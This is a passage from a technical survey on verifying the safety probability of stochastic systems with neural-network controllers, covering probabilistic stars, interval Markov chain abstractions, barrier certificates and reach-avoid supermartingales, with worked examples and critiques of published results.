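Probabilistic stars avoid approximating the network. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a probabilistic star by a centre c, a matrix V, linear constraints Cα ≤ d and a normal distribution for the random vector α. The star contains the states c + Vα for all α that satisfy the constraints, and its probability is the chance that α satisfies them.

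A linear layer changes only c and V. A ReLU neuron changes nothing if its input is positive throughout the set. If the input is negative throughout, the neuron's output is zero, which also changes only c and V. If the input takes both signs, the verifier splits the set in two by adding the constraint "input positive" to one part and "input negative" to the other, then sets the neuron's output to zero in the second part. Splitting preserves the total probability, but n such neurons can produce up to 2^n sets.

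Every later state is a function of the same α, so the sets also preserve the dependence between steps. "Safe at every step up to T" becomes a longer list of constraints on α, and the probability that α meets them all is the safety probability, so no union bound is needed. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, presents a tool that uses this idea to check requirements on whole runs of systems with linear dynamics, controlled by networks with piecewise linear activations.

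Exact propagation can take a lot of computation even for a single pass through a network. One of their tests uses ACAS Xu, a family of networks for aircraft collision avoidance. For one network and one safety property, the exact method took 1,287 seconds and produced 376,352 output sets, of which 80,621 were unsafe. It put the probability of a violation at 0.0000091. When the tool discarded sets with a probability below 0.00001, only 4,874 sets remained and the run took 228 seconds, but the upper bound rose to 5.4% because the discarded sets might all have been unsafe. If a closed loop lost 5.4% of the remaining probability at every step, more than half of the total would be unaccounted for after 13 steps.

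Even the exact figures may be inaccurate. A violation probability of 0.0000091 should produce about 90 violations in ten million random samples, but Tran and colleagues' simulation of that size found four. For another network, the upper bound after discarding sets is 0.9853, below the supposedly exact value of 0.9866, which would be impossible if the calculations were free of error. A likely cause is the numerical integration of the normal distribution over many small sets, and a sound bound would have to include that error.

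The tool checked a requirement for a neural cruise controller at four horizons, and the probability of meeting it was 0.9512 at each one. The check took 1.8 seconds at T = 10, 5.9 at T = 20, 9.1 at T = 30 and 29 at T = 50. A competing method took 13 to 357 seconds, although it computes a margin of satisfaction instead of a probability.

StarV models uncertainty as a truncated normal distribution over a set of inputs. If only the starting state is random, one draw determines the whole run, and the safety probability may stop changing after the early steps. Fresh noise at every step would add new random variables and new splits. In the running example, every set that reaches the controller after the first step contains both positive and negative states, so the number of sets would double each time, reaching 512 at T = 10 and about 6 × 10^29 at T = 100. These splits would occur even though both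 halves always follow the same update, x' = 0.5x + v.

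## How do errors accumulate in finite abstractions?

A finite abstraction divides the safe set into cells once, before the analysis begins, whereas probabilistic stars split again at every step. Each cell becomes one state of a Markov chain, and all unsafe states form one more state, which the chain never leaves once it enters. The chain is the same size at every horizon, but it records only which cell the system is in, not where in the cell, and this adds error to the bound at every step.

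### One point for each cell

The simplest construction chooses a representative point in each cell. The transition probability from one cell to another is then the probability that the system moves from the first cell's point into the second cell. *FAUST²* (Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate, 2014) describes a software tool that builds Markov chains this way and bounds their error, using a result from a 2010 paper by Alessandro Abate and colleagues.

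The derivation needs three quantities. Let w be the largest diameter of a cell and V the volume of the safe set. Let t(y|x) be the probability density of the next state y from the present state x, and suppose that moving x by a distance d changes this density by at most Hd at every y. Write s_k(x) for the true probability of staying safe for k more steps and ŝ_k for the chain's value. For a state x in a cell with representative point z,

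s_{k+1}(x) − ŝ_{k+1}(z) = ∫ s_k(y) [t(y|x) − t(y|z)] dy + ∫ [s_k(y) − ŝ_k(y)] t(y|z) dy,

where both integrals run over the safe set. The first is at most HwV in magnitude, because s_k is at most 1. The second is at most the largest error that was already present after k steps. Each step therefore adds at most HwV, and

error after T steps ≤ T · H · w · V.

In the running example, H is 1.94 and V is 2. With cells of width 0.1, each step adds 39 percentage points to the error bound, which passes 100% at the third step. Keeping the bound to at most 1% requires about 77,000 cells at T = 100 and ten times as many at T = 1,000.

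To keep the same error bound, a horizon ten times as long needs cells a tenth as wide. With one state variable, that means ten times as many cells, and with four it means 10,000 times as many. The table of transition probabilities has an entry for every pair of cells, so with four variables it could grow by a factor of 100 million.

As with Gaussian mixtures, weaker noise loosens the bound. According to the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), this error bound grows without limit as the noise's standard deviation σ goes to zero. In the running example, H is proportional to 1/σ², so halving σ quadruples the error bound, even though failures become far rarer.

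A 2013 refinement by Soudjani and Abate, which the tool also includes, replaces the single constant H with a separate one for each pair of cells. It starts from a coarse grid and splits cells only where the local error is high. For narrow cells in the running example, the local constants cut the error bound by a factor of about 2.4. The bound still contains the factor T, and Soudjani and colleagues leave bounds for infinite horizons to future work.

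### Intervals in place of points

An interval Markov chain accounts for the uncertainty within each cell by storing, for every pair of cells, lower and upper bounds on the transition probability that hold for all starting points in the first cell. Cauchi, Laurenti and colleagues (2019), in *Efficiency through Uncertainty*, compute these bounds for linear systems with normal noise. They report abstraction errors orders of magnitude smaller than those of existing methods, and verify models with more than ten continuous variables.

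Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, extend the construction to neural networks:

1. Bound propagation gives linear lower and upper bounds on the network over one cell. Together they enclose every possible noise-free next state.
2. A change of coordinates makes the noise independent along each axis, so the probability of landing in a box-shaped cell is a product of one-dimensional normal probabilities.
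3. That probability is highest when the noise-free next state is as close as possible to the centre of the target cell, and lowest when it is as far away as possible. Evaluating the formula at these extremes gives the two bounds.

In the running example, the noise-free next state from the cell between 0.8 and 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.5, so the probability of leaving the safe set at the next step is between 0.8% and 2.3%. If the verifier had only constant bounds on the controller's output, it could only establish that the noise-free next state lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and the probability range would widen to 0.3% to 5.5%.

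Worst-case safety then follows by backward recursion. Let f_k(i) be the bound on the probability of failing within k steps from cell i. It starts at f_0 = 0 for safe cells and is always 1 for the unsafe state. For every safe cell,

f_{k+1}(i) = max Σ_j p_j f_k(j),

where the maximum is over all probabilities p_j that respect the intervals for cell i and add up to 1. No general-purpose solver is needed. The verifier sorts the cells by f_k and gives the worst ones as much probability as their upper bounds allow, while reserving enough to meet the lower bounds of the others.

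The requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 is essential. With ten cells in the running example, the upper bounds on the transition probabilities out of each cell add up to 1.155. A recursion that used only these upper bounds would inflate its values by up to 15.5% at every step, or by a factor of about 76 after 30 steps. *Formal Verification of Stochastic ReLU Neural Network Control System* (Sun, 2020) starts from such a recursion, then tightens it by counting the most dangerous cells first and stopping once their probabilities add up to 1.

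### How interval width becomes false hazard

If the true probability of staying safe for one more step is 0.999 from every point of a safe cell, but the verifier can prove only that it lies in [0.99, 1], the recursion uses 0.99 at every step.

| T | True safety probability | Certified lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.366 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.000043 |

The interval is only 0.01 wide, but it implies a hazard of 1% per step where the true hazard is 0.1%. The difference is false hazard, which is risk that exists only in the abstraction. It raises the failure bound at every step, just as true hazard does, so a small one-step error makes the bound useless at long horizons.

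The literature describes the maximum in the recursion as the choice of an adversary, an imaginary opponent that picks the worst distribution the intervals permit. In the definition by Cauchi and colleagues, the adversary chooses again after every step and may pick a different distribution each time the system returns to the same cell. Noise in a real system spreads the state over a cell, but the adversary can always treat the state as if it were at the cell's riskiest point.

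The adversary can also combine probabilities that no single state produces. For the cell between 0 and 0.2 in the running example, the recursion uses two maxima at once: the probability of landing between 0.8 and 1, which is highest from 0.2, and the probability of landing between −1 and −0.8, which is highest from 0.

The next table applies the recursion to the running example, with exact bounds on the controller and cells of equal width.

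| Cells | Long-run hazard in the chain | Failure bound, T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 21% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.69% | 5.9% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.15% | 1.2% | 13% | 77% |
| True value | 0.051% | 0.44% | 4.9% | 40% |

With a single cell, the recursion reproduces the product bound from the riskiest state. With ten cells, the estimated hazard is just under three times its true value. At T = 26, the ten-cell bound is 3.5%, while the additive error of the Gaussian mixture has already reached 100%, even with cells half as wide. The additive error is larger because it treats all misplaced probability as potential failure. In the interval recursion, misplaced probability raises the bound only by the difference in future risk between the cells, and most cells in the running example have almost the same future risk.

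An interval chain also gives a lower bound on the failure probability if the recursion takes the minimum instead of the maximum, which shows how loose the upper bound may be. For ten cells at T = 100, the lower bound is 2.1%, so the true value lies between 2.1% and 13%. With a single cell, the lower bound is the one for the safest state. A large gap between the two bounds is a reason to refine the cells, since most of the upper bound is true risk when the gap is small.

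Refining every cell takes a lot of computation, so many methods refine only some. *Specification-Guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) checks the requirement on a partition, finds the states where the result is still undecided, and selects which cells to split next.

### Barriers and abstractions approximate the same recursion

*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) compares barriers and abstractions using the dynamic program that computes the exact failure probability backwards from step T. Both methods replace the program's value functions with upper bounds. An abstraction uses bounds that are constant on each cell and updates them at every step. A barrier certificate starts from a function B that is at least 1 on the unsafe set and at least 0 elsewhere, then adds β at each step instead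 of computing the update. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) uses the same dynamic programming view to derive barrier conditions for safety and reach-avoid properties over finite horizons.

Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that, at any fixed horizon, the abstraction's bound converges to the true value as the cells shrink. Barriers with a constant β have no such guarantee in general.

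They test both on x' = x + v, where the noise v has a standard deviation of 0.1. The safe set is from −1 to 1, the starting states are from −0.25 to 0.25, and T = 10.

| Method | Certified safety probability |
|---|---|
| Polynomial barrier, degree 2 | 0.001 |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 4 | 0.8275 |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 16 | 0.8386 |
| Neural barrier, two layers of 32 neurons | 0.802 |
| Interval chain, cells of width 0.1 | 0.751 |
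| Interval chain, cells of width 0.02 | 0.975 |
| True value | 0.9884 |

The coarse chain gives a looser bound than most of the barriers, so an abstraction is not automatically tighter. Its cells are as wide as one standard deviation of the noise, which gives the adversary a lot of freedom. With cells a fifth as wide, the chain gives a tighter bound than every barrier in the test.

A more flexible barrier could not have closed the gap. From the riskiest starting state, 0.25, the mean time to failure is about 106 steps. By the earlier limit, certificates with a constant β cannot prove a failure bound below T divided by this mean, which is 9.4% here. Such certificates can therefore guarantee a safety probability of at most about 0.906 in this test, whether they use polynomials or networks of any size.

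The abstraction is accurate but computationally demanding, because it has to solve one small optimisation problem per cell and per step, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Laurenti and Lahijanian also show that a cell width of e/(TL) guarantees a total error of at most e, where L limits how quickly the transition probabilities change with the starting state. This width shrinks in proportion to 1/T, as in the older method with representative points. They call this rate conservative and recommend computing the upper and lower bounds instead.

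*Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) combines barrier functions with finite abstractions. The barrier has one constant value per cell, and the method checks the drift condition against the same transition intervals that an interval chain uses. An optimiser then finds the best constants without a recursion over the time horizon T. On a two-dimensional system with a non-convex safe set and T = 10, this method certified a safety probability of 0.93 in 69 seconds. A neural barrier took an hour to reach the same value, and a degree-30 polynomial barrier reached only 0.075 in 197 seconds.

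With ten cells in the running example, the best such barrier gives a bound of about T/690. At T = 100 this is 14.5%, compared with 13% from the full recursion. The difference matters only at longer horizons, since the barrier bound is vacuous from about T = 690, while the recursion's bound never reaches 100%. At short horizons, most of the slack comes from the intervals, which both methods use.

### Bounding distance instead of probability

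A verifier can also ask how far apart the system and its abstraction may drift. Suppose that the running example and a simplified model receive the same noise, and the model rounds its state to the nearest cell centre after every step. With cells of width w, the distance d between them satisfies

d' ≤ 0.5d + w/2,

so a pair that starts at most w apart stays at most w apart for all time, just as contraction kept the Wasserstein error bounded. For w = 0.1, the real system is safe whenever the model stays within |x| ≤ 0.9. But this smaller safe set has more than three times the hazard of the original, and the extra risk acts at every step.

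Approximate simulation relations, which Sofie Haesaert, Sadegh Soudjani and others developed, make this argument more flexible by allowing rare exceptions. They use a distance r and a deviation probability δ. Whenever the two states are within r of each other, it must be possible to draw their noise jointly so that they are still within r after the next step with probability at least 1 − δ. The pair then stays close for T steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^T, which gives

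failure probability ≤ (failure probability of the model on the safe set shrunk by r) + 1 − (1 − δ)^T.

One can reduce r by accepting a larger δ. In the running example, using the same noise for both systems gives r = 0.1 and δ = 0. Drawing the noise so that the two next states coincide as often as possible before rounding halves r to 0.05, but this coupling fails with probability 4% at each step. The term for deviations is then 33% at T = 10 and 98% at T = 100. For a contracting system and a long horizon, accepting a larger distance is clearly better, because even δ = 0.0001 adds 9.5 percentage points at T = 1,000.

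The 2021 survey also describes stochastic simulation functions, which measure the mismatch between the two systems and must shrink in expectation, apart from a constant added at each step. The resulting bound has the same two cases as Kushner's bound for contracting barriers, with the mismatch in place of the barrier. It tends to 1 or more as T grows, unless the added constant is zero. According to *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, this approach can outperform the bound THwV when the noise is weak, because its error stays bounded as the noise vanishes. But the approach needs a form of stability that makes paths from different starting states converge.

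### When the horizon is infinite

When T has no limit, the interval recursion's lower bound on the safety probability is zero if every group of safe cells has a positive upper probability of exit. By the same block argument as for the floor, the adversary can then make failure certain. The bound can be positive only if some group of safe cells has an upper exit probability of exactly 0. In that case, it is the worst-case probability of reaching such a group before failing.

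This makes an infinite-horizon result extremely sensitive to small errors in the network bounds. Suppose the noise in the running example is cut off at ±0.45, so that the safe set is invariant, and the verifier uses only constant bounds on the controller's output over each cell. With cells of width 0.1, the highest possible next state from the outermost cell is 1.0, and the certified probability of staying safe for all time is 100%. Widening the cells to 0.2 raises that state to 1.05 and reduces the certified probability to zero.

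Abstractions can also miss guarantees that are easy to prove with barriers. In the earlier example x' = (0.5 + v)x, every cell contains non-zero states, which a large enough noise value can push out of the safe set, so the interval chain certifies nothing for an infinite horizon. Yet the barrier x² is a supermartingale, which proves that a run starting from 0.1 has at most a 1% chance of ever failing. This does not contradict Laurenti and Lahijanian's convergence theorem, which concerns a fixed, finite T.

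Another problem is deciding when to stop computing. For a finite horizon, the verifier runs exactly T rounds of the recursion. For an infinite horizon, value iteration usually stops when the values hardly change from one round to the next. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) explains that this is unsafe because the values approach the answer from one side only, so a small change does not show how close they are to it.

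The stopping rule can fail badly, as it does in the running example when the noise is halved to σ = 0.125. Even with exact transition probabilities, the first round gives a failure probability of at most 0.003% from any safe state, and the second changes the values by less than one in a million. A program with that tolerance would stop and report that the system will almost certainly never fail. The correct probability of eventual failure is 100%, because the mean time to failure is finite (230 billion steps).

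Interval iteration, a method due to Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege among others, computes a second sequence that approaches the answer from above, and stops only when the two sequences are close. A preparatory step must find the cells that can never reach the unsafe state and set their failure probability to zero, because the upper sequence would otherwise stay at 1 for those cells. In the low-noise example, the two sequences would stay far apart for an impractically long time, but the program would not report a false guarantee. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) proves the method correct in Isabelle/HOL, a system for computer-checked proofs.

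### Abstractions of neural systems

Adams and colleagues (2022) show what abstraction sizes are feasible when the dynamics themselves are neural networks. Each step of the abstraction involves a choice among several networks, for example one for each available feedback controller. Each task is to reach one or more target regions and avoid an obstacle.

| State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Cells in the final abstraction | Total time |
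|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 × 20 | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| 3 (a car overtaking an obstacle) | 4 × 50 | about 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| 5 | 5 × 100 | about 15,000 | 2 hours |

Adaptive refinement kept these cell counts low. For the car, a uniform grid at the finest cell size used would have needed about five times as many cells. The method splits cells that have both a wide gap between the two probability bounds and uncertain incoming transitions. In the car example, most of these cells lie around the corners of the obstacle.

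None of the tasks has a fixed horizon. In the car experiment, a starting state counts as successful if the lower bound on its probability of completing the task is at least 0.95. This bound can be high despite unbounded noise because the task ends when the car arrives, which limits how long it is at risk. The cell counts therefore do not show how many cells would be needed to guarantee continuous safety over thousands of steps.

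The paper's table of settings also lists a noise covariance for the five-dimensional system that is hard to reconcile with the results. The covariance is 0.05 along each axis, and three of the variables have limits of ±0.4. If 0.05 is a variance, the system leaves the permitted region with probability at least 20% at every step, whatever the controller does. Near-certain success would then be impossible from any state outside the target, yet the paper reports it for a large part of the region. The 0.05 is more plausibly a standard deviation.

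In Sun's experiment, a ReLU network with three hidden layers and 32 neurons in total steers a simulated robot to a goal, using laser-scanner measurements of the robot's distance to the surrounding walls. For each pair of cells, the verifier raises a probability threshold in increments until a solver proves that no state in the first cell can reach the second with that probability. For horizons of T = 3, 6 and 9, the bounds are tighter than those of an earlier interval method on the same coarse partition, but their gap from the simulated value widens as the horizon grows, as expected from false hazard. Sun defines the bounded quantity as the probability of being unsafe after k steps, so the bounds apply to the failure probability only if the robot cannot return to a safe cell from an unsafe one.

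Later work tries to reduce the intervals' effect without adding cells. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) uses the structure of systems whose transition probability is a product of one factor per state variable. Laurenti and Lahijanian note that constraints derived from this structure can make the bound tighter and easier to compute, since they rule out some combinations that the adversary could otherwise choose. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) also aims for tighter abstractions than those based on intervals.

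## Which methods give a useful guarantee for all time?

Unlike interval chains, barrier certificates can give a guarantee for all time even when no group of cells is without an exit, provided that the drift constant β is zero. For a known starting state x_0, the bound η + βT then becomes

probability of ever becoming unsafe ≤ B(x_0).

This follows from Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. For a non-negative supermartingale M and any positive number λ,

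P(M_k ≥ λ for some k) ≤ E[M_0]/λ.

A gambler who starts with 1 coin, never borrows and plays only fair or unfavourable games therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever holding 10 coins. The proof uses the stopped process, as for the linear bound, but with λ in place of 1. The bound does not depend on T, so it also holds for all time.

Zhi and colleagues apply the inequality with λ = 1 to barriers represented by neural networks. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to find such a function. A learner trains a candidate network. A verifier then either proves that the network meets the conditions or returns states where it violates them, and the learner adds those states to its training data.

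### Why better training cannot help the running example

The running example has no useful barrier with β = 0. Suppose there were one, and let b be its lowest value on the safe set, with b below 1. From any safe state, the next state is unsafe with probability at least p = 0.000063. The barrier is at least 1 there and at least b everywhere else, so

E[B(x')] ≥ p + (1 − p)b.

With β = 0, B(x) must be at least E[B(x')] at every safe state. Its lowest value b on the safe set must then satisfy b ≥ p + (1 − p)b, which means b ≥ 1. Ville's inequality therefore gives a vacuous bound for every valid barrier. A larger network or a finer partition cannot change this, so the learner and verifier would exchange candidates and counterexamples until they ran out of time.

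Small numerical errors are dangerous here because some invalid barriers almost meet the conditions. The best finite-horizon barrier for the running example starts at 0, and its expected value rises by only 0.00051 per step. A verifier with a tolerance of 0.001 would accept it as a supermartingale and certify that the system never fails. With the noise halved to σ = 0.125, the rise is about 4 × 10⁻¹², far below the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic for numbers near 1. Such errors only add up step by step over a finite horizon, but any positive error can invalidate an infinite-horizon bound.

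### Bounded noise

If the noise is cut off at ±0.5, the interval from −1 to 1 is invariant. The barrier that is 0 on this interval and 1 outside it satisfies every condition, so the failure probability is zero for all time.

A neural certificate is normally continuous, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1. No continuous barrier works in this example. At the safe state where B is lowest, the expected next value can't exceed the current one, so every possible next state must have the same lowest value. Applying the same argument to those states extends the lowest value outwards to the edge of the safe set, where continuity requires B to be at least 1.

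With a cut-off of ±0.45, the system cannot leave |x| ≤ 0.9. A continuous barrier can be 0 up to |x| = 0.9 and rise linearly to 1 at |x| = 1. This barrier is valid because a state with |x| between 0.9 and 1 moves at least halfway back to 0.9 in one step. Probabilistic certificates made from continuous networks therefore need some space between the invariant set and the unsafe states.

Zhi and colleagues also give a rule for almost-sure safety, meaning safety with probability 1, that doesn't need this space. The function B must be at most 0 on initial states and positive on unsafe ones. For some λ between 0 and 1, it must also satisfy

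B(x') ≤ (1 − λ)B(x)

for every possible noise value. In the running example with the cut-off at ±0.5, B = |x| − 1 meets this condition with λ = 0.5. The rule contains no expected value, so it amounts to a worst-case proof.

### Noise that fades at the equilibrium

For the system x' = (0.5 + v)x, whose noise disappears at x = 0, the barrier x² gave a failure bound of 1% from x = 0.1. A higher power |x|ᵖ is also valid if E[|0.5 + v|ᵖ] ≤ 1. For p = 20 this expected value is 0.9985, so x²⁰ is a supermartingale, and the bound from x = 0.1 falls to 10⁻²⁰. From x = 0.9, the bound falls from 81% to 12%.

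The risk over all time can be large even when the noise fades as the state approaches zero. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) describes a continuous-time system that would grow at rate 0.4 without noise, and whose noise is proportional to the state. If the noise coefficient is above about 0.89, the noise stabilises the system, and the state tends to zero with probability 1. But if the coefficient is 1 and the state starts at 1% of the unsafe level, the chance of ever reaching that level is still 40%.

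Multiplicative noise can also come from the controller. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, and it may draw new weights at every step. Suppose the system is x' = x + u with no outside noise, and the controller is u = −wx, where w is drawn at every step from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25. The closed loop is then x' = (1 − w)x, which is equivalent to x' = (0.5 + v)x, where v is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25.

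The state cannot leave |x| ≤ 1 if w lies between 0 and 2. A controller that redraws w whenever it falls outside this range therefore makes the safe set invariant, and it rejects 2.3% of its draws. In 2021, Mathias Lechner and colleagues developed a general method from this idea. They find a set of weights for which a trained certificate proves safety over an infinite horizon, then change the controller so that it never uses weights outside the set. Restricting the weights has the same effect as bounding the noise, but it would not help against unbounded gusts from outside the controller.

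The failure probability also depends on how often the controller draws its weights. If it draws w once and keeps it, 2.3% of runs have a w outside the range from 0 to 2 and eventually fail from any nonzero starting state. If it draws a new w at each step, a bad value is usually followed by better ones.

### Steady drift away from danger

The vehicle that moves away from a wall by x' = x + 0.1 + v has the barrier

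B(x) = exp(−3.2x).

The exponent is twice the drift divided by the noise variance, which makes the expected next value equal to the present one. The chance of ever hitting the wall is then at most 4.1% from a distance of 1 (the earlier bound), 0.17% from a distance of 2, and 0.007% from a distance of 3.

The guarantee depends strongly on the ratio of drift to noise. Doubling the noise's standard deviation reduces the exponent to 0.8 and raises the bound to 45% for a vehicle starting at distance 1. Without drift, the exponent is zero and the vehicle eventually hits the wall. This kind of guarantee suits a machine that moves away from a hazard, but not a drone that hovers in a room.

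### Infinite-time results for neural controllers

Zhi and colleagues tested infinite-horizon certificates on neural controllers for cart-pole, pendulum, and two standard verification benchmarks called Tora and B1. The controller receives the true state plus a sensor error, which is uniform between −r and r in each variable. Because this noise is bounded, an invariant set may exist. If none exists, Wu, Ong and Xue's theorem rules out any useful bound.

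Almost-sure certificates became harder to find as r increased. The ordinary rule produced no certificate for cart-pole at r = 0.01 or Tora at r = 0.02, although no simulated episode failed. A weaker 2-inductive rule succeeded in both cases. It lets the verifier assume that the last two states were in the certified region when proving that the next one will be. Neither rule produced a certificate for cart-pole at r = 0.03, where 207 simulated episodes failed, or for Tora at r = 0.04, where 1,113 failed.

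The same relaxation exists for probabilistic bounds. A k-inductive barrier may rise by up to c in expectation in a single step, but its expected value k steps later must be no higher than its present value. For k = 2, the scores at even steps form one supermartingale, and the scores at odd steps form another. The first starts at B(x_0) and the second at no more than B(x_0) + c. Applying Ville's inequality to both and adding the results gives 2B(x_0) + c. For general k, there are k such sequences, so

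probability of ever becoming unsafe ≤ kB(x_0) + k(k − 1)c/2.

With B(x_0) = 0.01 and c = 0.02, the bound is 4% for k = 2 and 100% for k = 10. In the tests, 2-inductive certificates took about 25% less time to find on average but gave looser bounds. For the lower bound on B1's safety, the time fell from 587 to 314 seconds. The relaxation cannot give a useful infinite-horizon bound for the running example, because any sound one must be vacuous.

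For the probabilistic bounds, Zhi and colleagues chose 10,000 initial states at random and simulated 10,000 episodes from each. The certified lower bounds on infinite-time safety fell towards zero as the noise grew, and the team then turned to finite horizons. Adding a training term that compares each candidate's bound with simulated safety rates raised the lower bounds by 47.5% on average. The published curves show the mean bound over the 10,000 states, so the worst starting state may be considerably less safe. Simulations also stop after finitely many steps, so they can miss later failures.

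Zhi and colleagues also state an infinite-time *upper* bound on safety, but no function B can satisfy its conditions as printed. The conditions require B to be larger on initial states than on unsafe ones and, at every safe state, to be at most γ times its expected next value, for some γ below 1. The highest value of B on the safe set would then have to be at most γ times itself, which is impossible for a positive number. Allowing B to be as high as 1 on unsafe states repairs the theorem.

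### Tasks that end

A reach-avoid property counts a run as successful if it reaches a target set before any unsafe state. Unbounded noise then no longer makes failure certain, because the system only has to stay safe until it reaches the target. A delivery drone, for example, is exposed to gusts only until it lands.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, prove such properties with a reach-avoid supermartingale. For a required success probability ρ below 1, this is a continuous function V such that

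- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x,
- V(x) ≤ 1 for every initial state,
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) for every unsafe state,
- the expected value of V falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 in one step from every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − ρ).

The proof sets the score to 0 when a run reaches the target and freezes the score if it rises to 1/(1 − ρ). By Ville's inequality, the probability that the score ever rises to that level is at most 1 − ρ. All other runs must eventually reach the target, because the score cannot go below 0 and so its expected value cannot keep falling by ε at every step. The expected number of steps before a run reaches the target or its score is frozen is at most 1/ε.

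Suppose the running example starts at 0.5 and has to reach |x| ≤ 0.3. The function V = 4x² is 1 at the start and at least 4 on unsafe states, and outside the target it falls by at least 0.02 per step on average. It therefore certifies a success probability of at least 75%, with no limit on T, and an expected time to the target of at most 50 steps. The true probability of failing before reaching the target is only about 0.3%, so the 25% bound from this simple function is again far too pessimistic.

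Chatterjee and colleagues point out that ε is needed only to prove that the system reaches its target. Without a target, ε must be zero because V cannot decrease from its lowest value, and the conditions become those of an ordinary barrier.

Žikelić and colleagues assume a closed and bounded state space that the system never leaves. Adding normally distributed noise to the state violates this assumption. *Quantitative Verification of Constrained Occupation Time for Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (Xue, Wang and Ong, 2026) avoids the assumption by using the stopped process and checking the certificate on every state a run could land in.

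### Very high success probabilities

A high ρ is hard to verify in practice because V must rise from at most 1 on initial states to at least 1/(1 − ρ) on unsafe ones. If the two sets are a distance of 1 apart and ρ is 99.9999%, V needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 999,999. Verifiers check the expected decrease in V at the centres of small cells and use the Lipschitz constant to cover the states in between, so a steep V requires very small cells.

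Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the logarithm of the certificate instead. The new function V must be at most 0 on initial states and at least log(1/(1 − ρ)) on unsafe ones. Outside the target, wherever V is below that threshold, it must satisfy

log E[exp(V(x'))] ≤ V(x) − ε.

If V meets these conditions, exp(V) is an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale. The next table compares the smallest possible Lipschitz constants for the two forms when the initial and unsafe sets are a distance of 1 apart.

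| Required success probability | Ordinary certificate | Logarithmic certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 6.9 |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 | 13.8 |

A typical ordinary certificate is nearly flat around the initial states and very steep near the unsafe ones. A verifier that uses a single Lipschitz constant for the whole space must therefore assume the steepest slope everywhere. Taking the logarithm spreads the rise more evenly. It also makes the expected fall harder to prove, because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, but Badings and colleagues find that the lower threshold matters more in practice.

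They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants for the networks and split cells only where a finer check could succeed. Together, these changes let them verify reach-avoid properties with probabilities as high as 99.9999%. They assume that the noise and the state space are both bounded. The verifier divides the noise values into cells, takes the highest value of the certificate over each cell, and weights it by the cell's probability.

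In continuous time, the certificate's expected rate of change replaces its expected one-step change. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar et al., 2026) uses a certificate that is at most 1 on initial states and at least b on unsafe states, which guarantees a reach-avoid probability of at least 1 − 1/b. The training loss measures the worst violation that bound propagation cannot rule out in each cell. Once the loss is zero, the certificate is valid everywhere and needs no separate verification.

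This method works for up to five state variables and can train the controller at the same time. For at least ten variables, Kong and colleagues use sampling and obtain a weaker guarantee that, with high confidence, the conditions hold outside a region of small volume. Ville's inequality does not cover runs that pass through this region, so the result doesn't prove the bound 1 − 1/b for the system.

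### What happens after arrival?

A reach-avoid certificate doesn't cover what happens after the system reaches the target. This doesn't matter for a drone that lands and switches off its motors. But if the running example keeps operating after it reaches |x| ≤ 0.3, its hazard soon returns to 0.051% per step, and it eventually fails.

A designer can add a finite-horizon bound for the time after arrival, or require only a limited stay. Xue, Wang and Ong bound the probability that a system visits a target at least k times before it becomes unsafe. One of their motivating examples is a drone that must spend ten minutes in total over a wildfire to collect enough data.

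Neustroev and colleagues aim to keep the system in the target forever once it arrives. Their certificate has an inner threshold a and an outer threshold b within the target, and they give 1 − a/b as a lower bound on the probability of never leaving after arrival. They assume that both the motion and the noise vanish at the equilibrium. But the noise on their inverted pendulum's angular velocity is constant, so it doesn't vanish there, and the specification requires the pendulum to stay in the target with probability 0.9. The target is bounded, and from any state in it, the noise has at least some fixed positive probability of pushing the velocity beyond its limit within one unit of time, so the pendulum eventually leaves with probability 1.

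The proof has a gap here. It applies Ville's inequality from the moment the certificate falls to a, but the conditions allow the certificate's expected value to rise again whenever the certificate is below a. The ratio a/b therefore bounds the risk of a single excursion above a, but the system may make infinitely many. The reach-avoid part of the theorem does not depend on this step.

*Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022) has the same problem. Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues consider target sets that the system can leave, and claim to prove that the system eventually stays inside with probability 1. Their certificate V must fall by at least ε in expectation wherever V is at least some level M. Outside the target, V must be at least M + LΔ + δ, where L is the Lipschitz constant of V, Δ is the largest possible step of the system,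 and δ is positive.

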